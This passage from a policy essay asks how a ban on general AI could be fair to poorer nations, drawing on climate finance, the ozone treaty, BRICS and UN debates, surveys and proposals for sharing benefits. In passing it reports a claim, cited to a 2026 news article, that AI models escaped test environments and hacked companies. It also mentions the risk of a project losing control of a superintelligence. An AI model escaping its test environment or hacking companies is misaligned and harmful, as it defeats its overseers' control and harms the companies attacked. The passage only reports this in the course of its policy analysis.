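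Greenhouse Development Rights, a method that Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and colleagues published in 2007, uses this idea to divide the cost of climate action between countries. It sets an income line, originally $7,500 per person a year, and asks nothing of people below it. A country's capacity is the total income its people have above the line. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, leaving out those from spending below the line. With equal weights, a country's share of the bill is

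½ × (its share of all capacity) + ½ × (its share of all responsibility).

The table applies this to two invented countries, assuming that emissions rise in proportion to income.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10 million people on $37,500 | 10 million on $17,500 and 90 million on $2,500 |
| Income above the line (capacity) | $300 billion | $100 billion |
| Emissions since 1990 | 4.5 billion tonnes | 1.6 billion tonnes |
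| Emissions that count (responsibility) | 3.6 billion tonnes | 0.4 billion tonnes |
| Share of capacity | 75% | 25% |
| Share of responsibility | 90% | 10% |
| **Share of the bill** | **82.5%** | **17.5%** |

The poor country's average income is $4,000, so a method based on averages would charge it nothing. This method charges the 10 million people there who are above the line. If the bill were $10 billion, each of them would pay $175, and each person in the rich country would pay $825. The 90 million people below the line would pay nothing.

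Under this method, the United States would have owed about a third of the bill in 2010, China about 5.5 percent and India about half a percent. Shares change as countries grow richer, which avoids the problem of a fixed list. Governments have never adopted the method, partly because the American share is so large.

### How the ozone treaty won over poor countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. It phases out CFCs and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got ten more years than rich countries to comply.

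The extra time was not enough for China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy fridges and did not want to depend on expensive Western substitutes for CFCs. They agreed to join after governments set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Rich countries finance the fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", such as the cost of converting a fridge factory to work without CFCs. It began with $160 million for three years, and another $80 million was to follow if China and India joined.

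Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, equal to roughly 3 percent of the climate finance they reported for 2024 alone. They largely stopped producing CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every country has joined the treaty, and the world has eliminated nearly 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

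Phasing out CFCs was easier than a ban on general AI would be, for several reasons. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest were already developing substitutes. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The costs were easy to measure because an engineer could estimate the price of converting a factory. Poor countries still got fridges after giving up CFCs, whereas existing AI could replace only some of what general AI might do.

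### The $100 billion promise

Climate change has been far more expensive, and what rich countries have paid has been harder to count. In 2009 they promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and they later extended the promise through 2025. They first met the target in 2022, two years late, according to OECD totals reported in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026).

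| Year | Reported climate finance |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion |

These totals include much more than gifts. The OECD counts grants and loans from governments, rich countries' share of lending by development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment that public money helped attract. The private investment came to $30.5 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Loans made up 67 percent of public climate finance that year, Free Malaysia Today reports.

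Governments usually count a loan at its full value, even though the borrower has to repay it. If a government gives up $20 million by lending $100 million at low interest, it can still report the full $100 million. Kowalzig and colleagues, writing for the charity Oxfam, count only the amount given up and leave out spending that has little to do with climate. They estimate that rich countries' real effort in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most about a third of the reported total.

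Oxfam campaigns for more aid, and its researchers accept that the official figures follow the agreed rules. A heavily indebted country has good reason to care whether its compensation is a grant or more debt, even though a loan that costs the lender nothing may still pay for a useful power line.

Little of the climate finance from developed countries reaches the poorest countries. Low-income countries received 7 percent of it in 2024 and lower-middle-income countries 39 percent, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. More than half went to richer developing countries or to projects that cover several countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion, down from $11.1 billion in 2022.

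### The $300 billion goal and the Antalya conference

In 2024 governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They did not say how much of it developed countries must provide. Kowalzig and colleagues note that all lending by development banks will now count, including the part that developing countries finance as shareholders. Under that rule, the 2024 total would have been about $21 billion higher without anyone paying more.

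Governments also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources by 2035. *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026) describes a Brazilian analysis which found that, on current trends, the world will fall $840 billion short of that. The article also reports that Britain is switching some of its climate grants to loans and using the savings to help cap bus fares at home.

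Most rich countries' earlier climate-finance pledges expired in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, finds that new pledges of public money come to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. The United States has withdrawn, while Germany, France and Japan have not yet announced their plans. Actual spending may fall by less than 70 percent, because those three countries may still pledge money and because these pledges cover only part of climate finance.

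Loss and damage means harm that countries can no longer prevent, such as homes lost to a flood. Small island states had asked for help with it since 1991, but governments did not agree to create a fund until 2022. By November 2026 the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion from 119 developing countries, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Pledges total roughly $800 million. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

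The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 did little to improve this. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear commitments on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the collapse and say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

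Governments had promised to triple finance for adaptation (preparing for a hotter climate) by 2035. At COP31 in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline, so the target has no definite amount. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that Ghana's minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings criticised this on behalf of African negotiators. Countries also pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

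Rich countries' climate payments have been substantial, but late, hard to verify and easy to cut. A poor country that accepted an AI ban in return for money would have reason to expect the same.

### Guterres's comparison

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN that AI and climate change were "chapters of the same story, the story of power", and that developing nations should have an equal voice in both, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). President Trump also compared the two, but argued that people had exaggerated both dangers.

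*UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Guterres demanded that "polluters must pay" for climate change. For AI, he asked governments to prepare for "responsible pacing", share information about risks and support independent oversight, which is much less than a ban. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports that he also compared AI to nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rivals found ways to avoid catastrophe.

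Finke compares AI's extinction risk to that of nuclear and biological weapons, but compares the benefits people would lose under AI restrictions to the costs of environmental rules. Climate agreements may therefore be useful for deciding who should pay for a ban but of little use for deciding who could be exempt from it.

### Why poor countries could not have later deadlines

Warming depends on the world's total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Malawi warms the planet as much as a tonne from Ohio, but low-income countries emit less than 1 percent of the total, so letting them emit for longer does little damage. Governments can also divide a limited amount of future emissions into national shares.

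Superintelligence differs from emissions because a single system anywhere could be catastrophic. Suppose a ban exempted 70 poorer countries for ten years, and each had an independent 1 percent chance during that time of hosting a project that lost control of a superintelligence. The chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51 percent. One percent is much too high an estimate for a project run by Malawi's own engineers, but a foreign company might move there because the ban did not apply.

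An AI ban might not survive the kind of cheating that the ozone treaty survived. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The cheating probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly. If a secret project had built a superintelligence in those years, a later crackdown could have been useless.

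A ten-year grace period would also be very long by AI standards. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build.

National quotas have a similar problem. If the world divided its AI training by population, India would get about 17 percent of the computation, which might be enough to train a dangerous system. Small countries could pool their quotas or sell them to an American company. A limit on the size of each training run would prevent this, but it would have to be the same everywhere.

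Computing power for permitted uses is easier to divide. A thousand small models that translate or diagnose crop diseases don't add up to a superintelligence, so a treaty could reserve some monitored chips for poorer nations. Officials could also give these nations' projects priority when granting exceptions to a computing limit set well below the dangerous level. This would treat countries differently without exempting any from the central ban.

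### What AI leaders owe

Rich countries' climate debt arises because the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous. The United States has produced about a quarter of all fossil carbon emissions so far and Africa about 3 percent, so Americans have used up room that Africans now need. Training GPT-4 used up nothing comparable, because it did not reduce the size of the model Malawi could train.

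AI leaders' research has reduced the computation needed to build dangerous AI, which forces a treaty to set a lower limit, but the lower limit takes nothing away from poorer nations. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the safe limit falls 27-fold in three years. A Malawian university could then build an equally able model with a twenty-seventh of the computation.

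AI leaders may still owe poorer nations something for creating the danger. One reason for counting emissions only from 1990 is that someone who burned coal in 1900 could plead ignorance. The heads of several leading AI companies can't plead ignorance, since in 2023 they signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It would be fair for these companies and their governments to pay for a ban's inspections. They would also keep the best existing models and most of the chips, so they could afford to compensate countries that had neither.

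Companies may also owe a debt for data. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites scholars who accuse Northern firms of "digital colonialism" for taking data from the global South and giving little back. If the accusation is right, it would justify paying for the data with or without a ban.

These debts are less certain than the climate debt, because greenhouse gases are already destroying crops and homes, while nobody has yet built general AI. A treaty could ignore the past and charge countries only by what they can afford, but the poor country's share of the bill in the example above would then rise from 17.5 to 25 percent, because its low emissions would no longer reduce it. If the treaty instead measured responsibility by each country's share of frontier AI training, and the rich country had done all of it, the poor country would pay 12.5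 percent. Poorer nations therefore have a financial interest in holding the countries that lead in AI responsible.

### Whether general AI is a necessity

Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) defines subsistence as clean air and water, enough food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. People can have all of these without general AI, as most people in rich countries do now. By this definition, general AI is not a necessity in the way that the emissions from the farmer's rice paddy are, though poor countries might claim that it is.

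Shue has also argued that poor people need energy, not the right to burn coal. Once they can afford solar power, their claim to high emissions weakens. Likewise, if existing drugs can cure a tuberculosis patient, she has a stronger claim to those drugs than to a machine that might invent better ones. Under a ban, rich countries would then have a duty to pay for the drugs, the clinic and the electricity.

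The argument is weaker for people with diseases that nobody can yet cure, because general AI may be the only way to find a treatment in their lifetimes. Nobody can know this in advance, so their claim is less certain than the farmer's claim to her rice. But they could die without a treatment, so it would be wrong to call their interest in general AI a luxury.

Even if some uses of general AI are necessities, a treaty could not easily permit only those uses. Climate policy can exempt emissions from rice paddies while taxing those from sports cars. But a general AI that can design a tuberculosis vaccine as well as the best scientists can also write advertisements or help build a superintelligence. Specialised AI is easier to separate by use, so officials could follow Shue by approving large models for malaria research before those for cosmetic surgery.

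### Payment, access and voice

Poorer nations would have to obey the same prohibition as everyone else from the start, so a fair treaty would have to treat them better in other ways. Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests of fairness in AI: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who helps set the standards, and whether poorer countries can build up their own abilities. They argue that rich countries have a duty to cooperate under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so help would not be charity. But the United States, the country with the most AI, has never ratified the covenant and so is not legally bound by that duty.

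A fund like the ozone treaty's could pay the costs of complying with a ban. If a university in Blantyre had to move its chips to a monitored data center, an accountant could work out the extra cost. Nobody could calculate the forgone benefits that way. For example, the earlier estimate of deaths from a ten-year delay to a tuberculosis treatment ranged from 74,000 to 5.5 million.

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from drilling. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government gave up. Drilling began in 2016. Poorer countries would have more trouble setting a price for forgoing general AI, because its value to them is harder to estimate than the value of oil.

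It also had leverage, because it could drill if the money did not come, just as China and India could have gone on making CFCs. Malawi can't credibly threaten to build general AI if rich countries fail to pay, and a country that could build it would endanger itself along with everyone else by doing so. Poorer nations could instead insist on payment before they joined, or refuse to admit inspectors until they were paid. Refusing inspectors might work for India, which has data centers worth inspecting, but it would do little for Malawi.

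Giving poorer countries a share in decisions would cost less than compensating them for forgone benefits. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. At Antalya, governments kept a majority for developing countries on the Adaptation Fund's 17-member board, according to Daily Sabah. The United States and China might refuse to let a similar body decide when to lift an AI ban, because a mistake could be catastrophic. They would have less reason to object if it controlled compensation, the supply of chips for permitted uses, or the order in which medical projects received exceptions.

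## What governments and people in poorer countries want

At the United Nations and elsewhere in 2026, leaders from developing countries asked for wider access to AI, safety rules and a part in writing those rules. In the speeches that news outlets reported, they neither called for a ban on general AI nor rejected one. Critics of a ban tend to assume that poorer nations would choose growth, while many supporters tend to assume that they would choose protection from a danger that others created.

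### What the BRICS leaders agreed

BRICS is a group of eleven countries that includes India, Egypt and Ethiopia as well as richer members such as China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026, on the weekend when Amodei published his call for slower progress. They declared that AI "presents immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". They also want AI to be safe and secure, with its risks reduced, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). The Irish Times concludes that the rest of the world wants access to AI while the West worries about extinction.

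The BRICS declaration doesn't mention a ban, which is weak evidence of what its members want. *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) reports that they adopted the text unanimously, even though Iran and the UAE are at odds over the Middle East. Governments usually leave their disagreements out of such texts, so the members may have opposed a ban, disagreed about it or simply not raised it.

The leaders also promised to carry out a statement on AI governance from their 2025 summit, which is harder to reconcile with a ban. As D'Auria summarises it, every country has the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever its stage of economic development. India could cite this right against a treaty that let the United States keep models India could not build. The objection would be weaker against a ban that bound every country, because each could still develop whatever AI the treaty allowed. Inspections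 may be a bigger problem, because the BRICS leaders wrote that AI governance must respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would enter other countries' data centers.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said more about safety than the joint text does. SAnews, the South African government's news agency, quotes his speech in *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He listed dangers that AI developers themselves describe, including help with biological weapons and systems that people may be unable to control. He proposed an international mechanism for evaluating AI independently, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards that get stronger as AI becomes more capable. *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026)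 links the proposal to cases in which AI models escaped test environments and hacked companies.

Ramaphosa wants "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries, and he told the other leaders neither to fear AI nor to approach it recklessly. He also wants progressively stronger safeguards. He didn't say at what level of capability, if any, companies should have to stop, though a campaigner could present a ban as the last of these safeguards. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country, so we can't assume he speaks for poorer countries such as Malawi.

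### The UN debates of September 2026

Later that month, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Raising AI did not necessarily mean supporting restrictions on it. President Trump also spoke about AI, but he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

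The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times reports that she also objected to these countries being given standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, also warned about depending on other people's technologies and rules.

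Wagner spoke at the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the two leading countries disagreed there. The United States opposed a global regulator, while China called for stronger regulation and emergency response. The two also reached a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. Poorer nations that want binding global rules would therefore have to persuade the United States, which has the most AI chips.

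African leaders had voiced similar worries a year earlier. In September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, asked the Security Council for urgent international regulation of AI and fair access to it, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that speakers at the debate also warned that misused or weaponised AI could threaten humanity's existence. They were mainly concerned about military AI, a narrower worry than the one behind most proposals for a ban.

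Many poorer nations have backed binding limits on autonomous weapons, one military use of AI. West African governments called for a treaty on these weapons at a 2024 meeting in Freetown. India has resisted such a treaty, and in December 2023 it was one of four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general to report on the weapons, while 152 voted in favor. The West African position shows that poor countries' governments will support restricting AI that they expect others to use against them. General AI is a harder case because they could also expect medicine and economic growth from it.

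### The Global Dialogue and China's alternative

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't adopt binding rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Governments that voted yes agreed to have experts study AI, but they didn't commit to do anything if the experts find that it is dangerous.

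China wants a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that a few countries and companies might end up with AI to themselves. At the BRICS summit, Xi Jinping also promised to help set up an open-source AI community, run training courses and build smart factories. A poor country might join China's organisation mainly to get this help, so joining would be weak evidence of its views on restricting AI.

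Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, made one of the clearer objections to early restrictions at a conference in Shanghai. He said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first need to be able to seize the opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He no longer speaks for a government, and his argument is stronger against rules that stop Mongolian start-ups than against a ban on systems that only a few foreign companies could build.

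India set similar priorities when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including skills, wider access, science and economic growth. Only one, trustworthiness, is mainly about safety.

### Disagreement among poorer countries

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts developing countries by what they can do with AI and what they want from its governance. The table's last column adds what each group might lose under a ban.

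| Countries | What they mainly want | What a ban might cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Most African Union members | AI that helps development | Later use of general AI built abroad |
| Southeast Asian countries | Safety rules that still leave them room to choose | New AI services and investment |
| India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Control over their own technology and rules | Their own attempts to build advanced AI |
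| Pacific and Caribbean island states | A voice through regional and international bodies | Later use of general AI built abroad |

The UAE is building a huge data center campus with American companies, including OpenAI, and a ban could make part of that investment worthless. The UAE could also afford to buy general AI early, so it has better reason than Malawi to expect a share of the benefits. India might accept a ban in return for a permanent seat on the body that ran it, although that would not help Malawi. In the New Delhi declaration, China and Russia supported a greater role for India and Brazil at the UN, including in the Security Council.

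Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will form a single bloc. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They also argue that the means to evaluate and use AI matter more than representation in international bodies. Both work at a university in Shanghai, and China's government is offering to supply some of those means. But they are right that representation does little for a country without experts. If American inspectors told a council that a model was dangerous and Chinese inspectors said it was safe, a Malawian delegate would have to rely on one of them.

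A government and its citizens can also want different things. A minister may want a national data center, while a village without electricity would gain more from a nurse. A ruler can benefit from using AI to monitor dissidents, while the dissidents are harmed by it. Eritrea has held no national election since it became independent in 1993, so its government's signature on a ban would be weak evidence that Eritreans agreed.

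### What surveys have asked

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. About half of Americans and nearly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. So people in poorer countries are not always the most enthusiastic. Many had heard little about AI. Fourteen percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans said they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans.

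Low public trust could be a problem for a ban led by the United States and China. In the median country Pew surveyed, 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. By contrast, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to do so.

Other surveys found more optimism in poorer countries. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. In a 21-country survey for UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, 70 percent of people in countries with low and medium levels of development expected AI to raise productivity.

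Online surveys can be badly misleading about the poorest countries, where few people are online and those who are tend to live in cities and have more education. South Centre cites 23 percent internet use in low-income countries. Suppose a survey found that 80 percent of those users were optimistic about AI. Those optimists would make up about 18 percent of the population. Because the survey would leave out the 77 percent who are offline, the true share of optimists could be anywhere from about 18 to 95 percent.

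None of these three surveys included a question about banning general AI, so even a perfect sample would not show whether people support a ban. A farmer can like an app that diagnoses crop disease and still want superintelligence banned. The Future of Life Institute's poll on delaying superintelligence covered only Americans.

A useful survey in Malawi would have to mention both the danger and what people would give up to avoid it. Researchers could ask whether people would wait ten more years for a new tuberculosis vaccine if waiting cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, then vary the numbers to see when people changed their minds. They would also have to ask whether people believed the numbers, because someone who thinks the real risk is zero has no reason to wait.

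### Consent when people disagree about the risk

Suppose two governments would each accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe in return for general AI, but one opposes a ban because it thinks the risk is 1 percent, while the other supports a ban because it thinks the risk is 20 percent. Since they would accept the same level of risk, better evidence could bring them to agree, and an independent panel might provide it. If they agreed about the size of the risk but one was willing to accept more of it, a panel could not settle the disagreement, but compensation might.

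Governments that disagree about the evidence could still agree on a conditional treaty, which would ban general AI only if specified tests showed that it was becoming dangerous. Suppose an immediate ban would cost a country $10 billion in forgone benefits. If the country sees only a 5 percent chance that the tests will ever trigger a ban, its expected loss from signing is $500 million. A country that puts the chance at 90 percent gets most of what it wants. Ramaphosa's safeguards, which would grow with AI's capabilities, could work this way. But the tests might miss the danger or reveal it too late, and someone who already puts the risk at 90 percent would not want to wait for them.

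Requiring unanimity would protect every country from having a decision forced on it, but unanimity would be nearly impossible to reach. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 14 percent. Unanimity also favours whatever happens without an agreement. One country's refusal would let companies keep building general AI if a ban needed everyone's consent, but would stop them if building it needed everyone's consent.

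A majority vote is more practical, but the result depends on how votes are divided. If each state had one vote, the 97 smallest UN members could outvote the rest, although they have less than 5 percent of the world's people. If votes were divided by population, India and China together would have more than a third of the votes.

Losing a vote is also easier to accept when a later vote can reverse the result. This is a reason to require a larger majority for building general AI than for banning it, since governments can lift a ban but nobody can undo extinction. But lifting the ban later wouldn't help the tuberculosis patient who died while she waited. The argument for unequal majorities therefore depends on treating extinction as much worse than a very large number of separate deaths, which someone with Bostrom's person-affecting view might not do.

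Representation would give poorer nations a continuing say instead of one vote at the start. On the IAEA's 35-member board, some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and all the agency's members elect the rest so that every region has a place. A council on superintelligence could allocate seats by expertise and region in the same way. Malawi might win an African seat less often than South Africa, but it could still vote on who held it.

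A right of exit would let a government withdraw its consent if it changed its mind about the risk. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A similar right would undermine an AI ban, because the countries most able to build general AI could leave and build it. Malawi would endanger almost nobody by leaving, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would lose access to AI chips, so the right would be worth little to it.

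The same threat makes it hard to tell whether a country really agreed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state forced another into it by military threats. Developing countries wanted economic pressure to count too, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it. If Malawi signed a ban to keep its access to chips, its signature would be legally valid but would not show that its government thought the ban was fair.

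## Ways to share benefits when general AI is not built

A ban could harm poorer nations a lot and still be fair to them if they got enough in return. People who hold this view accept that waiting for general AI would hurt many people, a lot of them poor. But they think everyone else would benefit so much from preventing a catastrophe that those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

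Suppose a ban is worth $1,000 a year to each person in a rich country because it makes a disaster less likely, but costs each person in a poorer country $30 a year, after counting the added safety. If poorer countries have three times as many people, compensating them fully would cost each person in a rich country $90 a year and leave that person $910 better off. Without this compensation, people in poorer countries would be paying for the safety of people in rich ones.

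Compensation works better for countries than for individuals. If a tuberculosis patient dies while waiting for a drug that general AI would have found, no payment can help her. Her government could use the money to save other patients, so that the ban did not increase total deaths, but her own complaint would still be valid.

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would distribute profits from advanced systems, but there would be no such profits under a ban. Poorer nations could still be offered AI that the treaty permits, money from other sources, and a claim on general AI if governments later allow it.

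### Profits that would not exist

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the research group GovAI, finds three motives for sharing. Some people want growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. Others want those countries to control their own technology. Leading states may also share AI to win allies or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. A ban would strengthen this last motive, because the United States and China would need other countries to admit inspectors and turn away companies that want to build general AI there.

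The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2019. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Making the promise costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay.

Suppose a clause required companies to give poorer nations a fifth of any annual profits above 1 percent of world output, a threshold of about $1.1 trillion. A company that earned $2.1 trillion in a year would owe $200 billion. By the end of 2025, no company had earned even a fifth of the threshold in a single year. A ban on general AI would remove the most plausible way for a company to reach it, so poorer nations would receive nothing from the clause.

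OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent instead. That stake would still have value if general AI were never built, but probably much less than if it were.

Dennis and colleagues also discuss an international fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer nations. One advantage they see is that the shares would rise as AI disrupted economies, so the fund would have the most money when people needed it most. But the shares would probably fall when governments announced a ban, just as compensation came due. A fund meant to pay that compensation would do better to hold government bonds.

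But a ban would weaken some objections to sharing. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving chips away from leading developers could slow frontier AI and delay its benefits. This concern would mostly no longer apply if a treaty had already stopped frontier development. Companies would also own chips that they could no longer use for large training runs, so they would give up less by lending some of them.

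### Access to permitted models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people the market serves badly. It would set affordable prices and work with local businesses and charities to find out what people need. The proposal is partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Membership could also be a reward for countries that joined a safety agreement.

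Under a ban, the Collaborative could not develop new frontier models, but it could still buy licences for existing ones, adapt them and help people use them. This might be quite valuable to people who can't afford the best models now. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Subscriptions for a million nurses and teachers would cost $240 million a year at that price.

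AI companies could charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do. Dennis and colleagues doubt that they will cut prices much, partly because some already sell at a loss and users in rich countries could pretend to live in poorer ones. But in August 2025 OpenAI began selling a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Governments have done little so far to help poorer countries buy AI. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, enough for about 33,000 full-price subscriptions for a year.

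Access to AI would compensate a poorer country for a ban only if the country couldn't otherwise get that access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish resources that spread through markets from those that somebody deliberately shares. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model. A treaty that offered Malawi free use of such a model would give it something it already had. To compensate Malawi, rich countries would have to provide a model it couldn't otherwise get, or pay for the phones and electricity people need to use one.

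That second kind of help may matter more. Ho and colleagues concede that the obstacles to benefiting from AI are much more basic than a lack of access, and doubt that their Collaborative would be an efficient way to promote development. Dennis and colleagues cite a study which found that 47 percent of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12 percent of rural people there. They recommend paying for digital infrastructure immediately, because it helps people with or without AI and creates few security risks.

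The security risk of sharing a model depends on how people get access to it. If they use it over the internet, its owner can block someone who tries to design a weapon, but can also cut off a whole country. If they download it, nobody can take it away later, even from a terrorist. Under a ban, this choice would apply only to models the treaty allowed, so the danger would be smaller than with general AI.

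A compromise could follow the example of the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, another precedent that Ho and colleagues mention. The agency keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough for one large reactor, and will sell it to a member country that can't buy fuel elsewhere. A treaty body could likewise keep copies of permitted closed models and run them for any member whose supplier stopped serving it. Companies would have to trust the body to protect the copies from theft.

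### Computing power and know-how

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers countries AI infrastructure as a reason to join. Officials would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to everyone else. Machines for making chips would be much harder to get, because the United States and China would both have to agree to each sale. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

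Being allowed to buy chips is of little use to a university that can't afford them. The draft doesn't require companies to sell to poorer members, and it doesn't set a price. It also lets the governing council limit how many chips the world produces each year, which could push prices up. Council members would fund the coalition's regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it and poorer members would pay nothing toward it.

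*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on a similar incentive. It proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if inspectors have certified their rules for frontier AI. Getting certified could be a burden for a country with few regulators, so rich countries might have to pay for that too.

A better offer would be a shared pool of chips, which Dennis and colleagues compare to the particle accelerators that European countries built together at CERN. Renting ten thousand H100s for a year at 2025 prices of $2 to $3 per chip per hour would cost $175 million to $263 million. The chips could run about 600 copies of DeepSeek-R1, each answering many people at once. They could also reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so the pool would need constant monitoring.

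Dennis and colleagues note that monitoring can undermine the purpose of sharing, because a country that accepts chips on another country's terms doesn't fully control its own technology. Under a ban, though, inspectors would monitor American and Chinese data centers too. Poorer nations would have less reason to object if the rules for a shared pool were no stricter than the rules for Google.

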